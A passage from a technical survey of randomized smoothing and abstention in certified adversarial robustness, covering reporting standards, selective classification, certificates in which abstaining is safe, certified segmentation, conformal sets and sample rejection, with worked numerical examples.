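In the paper's attack tests, the smoothed model never abstains and returns the majority class on every query. One of the attacks, model inversion, reconstructs a typical face for a person in the training data by repeatedly altering an image based on how the label changes. It succeeded for 73% of the people targeted without smoothing, and for 4% with σ = 0.1 and 100 votes.

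Forcing an answer matters most when there are few votes, and some of the experiments used only 10. With 10 votes, PREDICT would return a class at α = 0.01 only if the vote were unanimous, and at α = 0.001 it would always abstain. A model that always abstains would reduce the attack's success to zero, but it would also be useless to everyone else. Forcing an answer keeps abstentions from contributing to the reduction, so it measures only what smoothing itself hides.

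When the classifier is forced to answer, α no longer limits the chance of returning a class other than g(x), and on a near-tie the majority vote is wrong about half the time. A test with forced answers therefore evaluates a different system from one that runs PREDICT. If the deployed system will abstain, the most informative test runs the attack both with abstention and with forced answers, and reports the abstention rate on ordinary inputs beside the results. A defence that lowers an attack's success from 73% to 4% while abstaining on 2% of ordinary inputs is useful. If it abstains on 70% of them, most of the gain may come from refusing to answer.

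### What to report

A reader can interpret a certified accuracy, and compare it with another, only if the paper states the following:

- n0, the number of selection votes, because a small batch adds abstentions through wrong picks.
- n, the number of estimation votes drawn for each input, and the number counted if the method discards any. Methods that stop early, such as the confidence sequences in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, use a different number for each input, so the average and the maximum are both needed.
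- α, the failure probability for each call, and ρ if the paper gives a lower bound for the whole test set.
- σ, the noise level at prediction time, and the noise used in training if it was different. A paper that picks the best σ for each radius should name the σ behind each figure, because no single classifier achieves all of them.
- The abstention rate, separate from the rate of wrong answers. Without it, nobody could have known that abstention accounted for much of the gap between the two kinds of noise in Li's intrusion-detection study.
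- The number of test inputs and how the researchers chose them. Every hundredth image of the ImageNet validation set gives 500 images and an uncertainty of about 4 points.
- Any reruns. Up to ten attempts per input at α = 0.001 have the same effect on the lower bound as α = 0.01, which for 49% on 500 inputs reduces it from 48.0% to 46.3%.

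## Selective classification and certificates that allow for abstention

Certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error. Selective classification, a much older idea than randomized smoothing, gives abstention its own penalty. A selective classifier pairs an ordinary classifier with a rule for when to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those inputs.

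### Choosing when to answer

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for when to abstain if the penalties are known. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a refusal and 0 for a right answer. If the most likely label is right with probability q, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − q, so the classifier should answer when q is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

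A neural network outputs a confidence score, such as the largest of its class scores, rather than q, and this score can be far from the true chance of being right. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to get a guaranteed risk from such a score. They set a threshold, count the errors among held-out labelled images that score above it, and compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.

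Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 labelled images score above the threshold and 12 of those are wrong, so the observed selective risk is 1.2%. The exact binomial upper bound at level 0.001 is 2.7%, and an operator who fixed this threshold in advance could promise a risk of at most 2.7%. Searching over several thresholds requires a correction, as repeated calls to PREDICT do. A binary search over the 2,000 images' scores takes 11 steps, and testing each at level 0.001/11 raises the bound to 3.1%.

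### A doubtful label and an unsettled vote

A selective classifier abstains when its label is probably wrong, whereas PREDICT abstains when the votes do not settle which class the smoothed classifier g would return. Either kind of abstention can occur without the other.

Suppose snow covers most of a stop sign, and f returns "speed limit" on 980 of 1,000 noisy copies. PREDICT returns "speed limit", and CERTIFY would give that prediction a large radius. If labelled photographs show that f is right on only 60% of snow-covered signs, a selective classifier with c = 0.2 abstains.

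Now suppose a stop sign is small and far away. On clean photographs of this kind, f is right 97% of the time, so a selective classifier that runs f once on the clean image returns a label. But noise at σ = 0.5 hides the lettering and the votes split 510 to 490, so PREDICT abstains.

In the 2019 ImageNet test, g was wrong on nearly two thirds of the inputs where the vote was close, so a close vote is also a sign that its label may be wrong.

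The vote share, however, is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. With 100 votes in the same test, PREDICT answered only when the leader was well ahead, but about a quarter of those answers were wrong. Li's intrusion-detection models never abstained on traffic from an unfamiliar dataset, although they were right only a third of the time. The share also depends on σ, so the same photograph can have a share of 0.95 at light noise and 0.55 at heavy noise.

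An operator can correct for this by treating the vote share as a raw score and setting the threshold on labelled images, separately for each σ. An attacker can change the vote share only at a limited rate by moving the input, which is an advantage over an ordinary confidence score. For example, raising a wrong class from a share of 0.6 to a threshold of 0.9 requires moving the input at least 1.03σ. The risk bound is not guaranteed to hold under attack, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

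Abstaining more often to gain robustness worsens performance on ordinary inputs. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that this trade-off exists in two-class problems for any choice of abstention region. Their numerical tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show the same trade-off with more classes.

### Certificates in which declining is safe

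An ordinary certificate guarantees that the classifier predicts the same class for every altered input within range. A weaker guarantee may be enough when the system has a safe fallback for abstentions. Under this guarantee, the classifier must label the original input correctly, but on an altered input it may either give the right class or abstain.

*Playing it Safe* turns a classifier that always answers into one that abstains on every input within a distance γ of the decision boundary. An input's signed margin is its distance to the boundary, with a minus sign if the original classifier gets it wrong. If F(t) is the share of inputs with a signed margin below t, then the share of original inputs that get a wrong answer or none is F(γ). An attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can cause a wrong answer on at most a share F(ε − γ) of them, because a move of length ε changes the signed margin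 by at most ε, and the new classifier gives a wrong answer only if the signed margin ends below −γ.

Raising γ increases the first error and lowers the bound on the second. At γ = ε/2, this error and this bound both equal F(ε/2). So if a classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of 80% of inputs, it can be converted into one that answers 80% of the original inputs correctly and, for 80% of them, gives no wrong answer anywhere within ε.

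The distance to a neural network's decision boundary is hard to find, so the experiments estimated it with an attack each time the classifier ran. The alternative, CARL, trains one network with an extra "abstain" class. Its training loss on an altered image is low when either the correct class or the abstain class has a high probability. The table gives CIFAR-10 results against an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last column is the share of images for which at least one attack caused a wrong answer without an abstention.

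| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rule, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Margin rule, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CARL, lighter penalty | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Margin rule, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, heavier penalty | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

CARL gives slightly more correct answers than the margin rule in both pairs of rows, but its resistance to attack is about the same, a little better in the middle pair and a little worse in the last. Its clear gain is on unaltered images, where selective risk falls from 10% to 2% in the middle pair and from 5% to 1.5% in the last. The last column was measured against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could raise its values.

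*Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) also adds an abstain class, but replaces attacks with a proof. It uses interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values each pixel could take and computes the range of every number in the network, layer by layer. An image passes if, for each wrong class, these ranges prove that the right class or the abstain class always scores at least as high. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the proof covered at least 36% of CIFAR-10 images, and the network labelled 44% of unaltered images correctly. At 16/255, the figures were 32% and 34%. The method uses no random votes, so its guarantee has no failure probability.

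A single abstain class may not capture every kind of altered image, so *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses several. In principle, one extra layer could merge these classes into one, but the computed ranges get looser with every layer. In a small example with 400 data points, a two-layer network with two abstain classes left 13 points without a proof, while a three-layer network with one abstain class left 21.

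On CIFAR-10, a shallow network's results improved with up to four abstain classes, then declined because most altered images went to the same few classes. With ten abstain classes, the results were worse than with one. Baharlouei and colleagues added a penalty for unused abstain classes, which kept performance steady from four classes up to twenty. They report that certified accuracy improved over a single abstain class by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST.

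Adding abstain classes to a network makes attacks succeed less often but lowers accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, a standard attack succeeded on 6.7% of images for a network with interval bounds and no abstain class, 4.2% with one abstain class and 3.9% with several. The error rates on clean images were 2.3%, 4.7% and 5.0%, respectively.

### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

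Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if tampered images can be detected up to some distance from the original, they can be classified correctly up to at least half that distance, provided computing time does not matter.

If a detector classifies x correctly and, at every point within ε of x, either predicts the correct class or abstains, it can be converted into a classifier that never abstains and is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x.

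1. Given an altered input within ε/2 of x, run the detector. If it returns a class, return that class, which must be right.
2. If it refuses, search all the points within ε/2 of the altered input for one that it accepts. The search cannot fail, because x is such a point.
3. Return the class of the accepted point. That point is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its class is right.

The search is impractical for a neural network, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, so a detection claim that implies a classifier more robust than any built so far deserves suspicion.

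He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of Euclidean norm 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at norm 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another was reported to resist changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not ones designed to evade them.

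Certified results closely match the factor of two between the detector's radius and the classifier's. The 2021 detector with an abstain class had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255, while the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. The detector had 32% at 16/255, and the best classifier 33% at 8/255. Tramèr cautions that his theorem means less for certified results, since extra computation plausibly improves certificates. The detector's practical advantage is that it runs efficiently.

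The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust within ε/2 becomes a detector for ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. A certificate can replace the search for such a point. With randomized smoothing, this means running CERTIFY on each image and accepting the image only if its certified radius is at least ε/2.

Suppose "stop sign" has probability 0.80, a single rival has the rest, and σ = 0.5, so that g returns "stop sign" everywhere within 0.42 of the photograph. If the system accepts only answers with a radius of at least 0.26, it accepts "speed limit" for an altered image only when g returns "speed limit" everywhere within 0.26 of that image. The balls around the two images cannot overlap, so the altered image is at least 0.68 away. Requiring a radius of 0.26 is equivalent to requiring a vote share of 0.7, and 0.68 is the switch radius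 of that threshold. A threshold's answer radius and switch radius always add up to twice the standard radius, so smoothing has the same factor of two.

All of these definitions count an abstention forced by the attacker as a success for the defence, which is the wrong measure if the attacker wants the model to abstain. The classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 guarantees a correct answer on those 39% of images. The detector with 37% at 8/255 guarantees only that it will not return a wrong answer on those 37%, and a much smaller perturbation might make it abstain on every image.

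### Labelling every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a model gives each pixel a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian". *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* shows why CERTIFY does not carry over directly to this task.

Treating the whole image's labelling as one class fails because the noisy copies almost never agree on every pixel. If 99 pixels are each wrong on 1% of copies, one is wrong on 5%, and the errors are independent, the whole labelling is right on only 35% of copies, so CERTIFY abstains. Certifying each pixel separately and keeping the smallest radius works better, but one unstable pixel can still force abstention on the whole image.

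The remedy is to let single pixels abstain. The procedure, SEGCERTIFY, takes a threshold τ of at least 1/2.

1. Draw n0 noisy copies of the image, run the segmentation model on each, and pick the most frequent class at each pixel.
2. Draw n fresh copies and count the votes for the chosen class at each pixel.
3. For each pixel, compute the probability that a class with true probability τ would get at least that many votes. This is the pixel's p-value.
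4. Decide which pixels pass, with a correction for the number of tests.
5. Return the class at each pixel that passes, abstain on the others, and attach one radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), to all the returned classes.

Every pixel uses the same noisy copies, so the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of pixels. The correction in step 4 is essential because each image has so many pixels. A traffic-scene image from Cityscapes has 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million. If each pixel had a failure probability of 0.001, up to about 2,100 pixels per image could have false certificates on average. The correction keeps the probability that any returned pixel has a false certificate to at most 0.001.

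The Bonferroni correction tests each of N pixels at level α/N. With τ = 0.75, α = 0.001 and 100 votes per pixel, a single pixel needs 89 votes for its class to pass, while each of 2.1 million pixels needs 98. A class with a true probability of 0.95 gets at least 98 votes only 12% of the time, so the method usually abstains on that pixel even though the probability is well above τ. With 1,000 votes per pixel, the requirement falls to about 83% of the votes, and the same pixel almost always passes.

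Holm's correction can certify slightly more pixels. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. In the Cityscapes example, if at least 78% of the pixels pass with 98 votes or more, pixels with 97 votes pass too. Both corrections are valid however strongly the pixels depend on one another, which matters because neighbouring pixels share the same noise. A user who can tolerate a few false pixels can use a looser version that limits the probability of k or more errors.

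The table gives results for 100 images from each of two datasets, using α = 0.001 and 10 selection votes. Pascal Context contains everyday scenes with 59 classes. The model first shrank each image to a quarter of its width and height.

| σ | τ | Votes | Radius | Cityscapes: right | Cityscapes: abstained | Pascal: right | Pascal: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 7% | 33% | 13% |
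| 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 82% | 13% | 23% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 29% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 10% | 61% |

Without smoothing, the same model labelled 87% of Cityscapes pixels and 33% of Pascal pixels correctly. On Cityscapes, abstaining on 7% of pixels lowered accuracy by only 3 points, so most abstentions were on pixels the model had mislabelled or on classes the score ignores. The abstentions tend to lie where several classes meet.

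Raising τ worked better than raising σ. The third row has a larger radius than the second and higher accuracy on both datasets. However, raising τ requires more votes, which slows prediction. A Cityscapes image took about 70 seconds with 100 votes and 230 seconds with 500, compared with 0.4 seconds for one run of the unsmoothed model. The number of votes also limits τ. With 300 votes, even a pixel with unanimous votes fails the corrected test once τ exceeds about 0.93, and in the experiments, accuracy collapsed just above 0.92.

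Pixel accuracy can hide which classes the certificates leave out. On Pascal Context at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95, 29% of pixels were classified correctly, but the mean intersection over union, which weights all classes equally, fell from 0.08 to 0.01. The remaining certificates must have mostly covered a few common classes.

Shrinking an image reduces noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. At σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75 on Cityscapes, the model classified 86% of pixels correctly at half scale and 34% at full scale. In a test on three-dimensional objects, the noise moved surface points from one part of the object to another. With the network most robust to this noise, raising τ from 0.75 to 0.99 increased the abstention rate from 16% to 60%, even though the number of votes also rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

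The theorem behind the method is slightly too strong. It states that a pixel that gets a class on the original image gets the same class on every altered image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(τ), but the proof shows only that the class stays the most likely one. Its probability may fall below τ, and the method then abstains on that pixel. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the stated radius is 0.17, but a perturbation of norm 0.008 can cause abstention on a pixel whose class has probability 0.76.

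The guarantee against wrong classes holds over a larger radius than the published one. If the right class has a probability above τ, every other class has a probability below 1 − τ, and only a perturbation larger than 2σΦ⁻¹(τ) can raise one of them above τ. In this example that distance is 0.34. The published radius is too large to guarantee an answer, but it could be doubled and still rule out a wrong class.

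### Coarser labels and sets of classes

Abstaining at a pixel gives the user no information, even when the votes rule out most classes. Suppose the votes at a pixel are 45% "car", 40% "truck" and 15% "road". No class comes near a threshold of 75%, but "vehicle", which combines cars and trucks, has 85%. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) arrange the classes in a hierarchy and fall back on a coarser label at pixels where the finer label is unstable. This lowers the abstention rate, but plain certified accuracy would reward a system for labeling everything "object", so they also propose a score that gives less credit for coarser labels.

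The same group applied pixel-wise certification to explanations, meaning maps of the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision, in *Pixel-Level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Marking each pixel as important or not turns the map into a two-class segmentation, which the thresholded vote can certify.

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of abstaining. It guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction researchers call this probability coverage, which is different from the share of inputs answered. To get 90% coverage with vote shares as the score, the method finds the true label's vote share on each of 1,000 labelled images and sets s to the 100th smallest. For a new image, it returns every class with a vote share of at least s. If s = 0.25, the pixel with votes of 45%, 40% and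 15% gets the set "car or truck".

An attacker can push the true label's share below s, but only by as much as the smoothing theorem allows. To keep the 90% guarantee against perturbations up to norm r, the threshold must drop from s to Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ). For s = 0.25 and r = σ/2, the new threshold is 0.12, and the set grows to include "road". Estimating the shares from few votes enlarges the sets further. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the number of votes that such sets need.

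PREDICT limits the chance of disagreeing with g on each input, whatever the true label. A conformal set has a 90% chance of containing the true label, but that is an average over inputs, so the chance may be much lower for some kinds of image. An attacker can still make the answer useless by altering an image until the set contains almost every class.

### Rejecting single noisy copies

A smoothed classifier can also abstain earlier, on individual noisy copies of the input. *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* (Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues, 2022) adds a rejector to a denoiser and an ordinary classifier, because the classifier is often unsure about denoised images. On CIFAR-10, this considerably raised accuracy on unaltered images, especially at medium and large σ, without lowering accuracy under attack.

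As with AuditVotes, counting votes only among the copies that survive makes the usual radius formula invalid. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, the September 2026 paper that audited that method, shows why with a small example. The input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and f returns class 0 for noisy copies below −1, returns class 1 for copies above 1, and rejects the rest. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 18.4% of all copies and class 1 gets 13.6%, so class 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes. The one-half formula gives a radius of 0.19, but by symmetry the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

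The formula fails because an attacker who moves the input also changes how many copies survive. The theorem limits how fast a single probability can change, but the share among survivors is a ratio of two probabilities. The theorem does apply to the probability that a copy both survives and gets class A. With 0.184 and 0.136, the full formula gives a radius of 0.1.

The corrected procedure uses the same filtered classifier and changes only the calculation. It counts rejected copies in the total and computes two upper bounds on the strongest rival's probability. The first comes from the rivals' own counts, and the second from the combined count of votes for A and rejections, since a rival's probability can be at most the remainder. The procedure uses the smaller bound and returns no class if A's lower bound does not exceed it. Suppose 60% of copies go to A, 25% to rejection, 10% to B and 5%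 to C. Ignoring sampling error, the first bound is 10%, which gives a radius of 0.77σ, and the second is 15%, which gives 0.64σ.

The procedure divides a third of the failure probability among the rivals to cover them all. It could instead use the whole third for the highest rival count, by the same argument that works for CERTIFY's runner-up.

The larger radius is valid if the surviving copies fill a convex region, one with no holes or dents, because the usual formula then holds for the vote share among survivors. Unless the region is known to be convex or to have some similar property, no vote share among survivors guarantees any radius, because for any share between 50% and 100% some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input.
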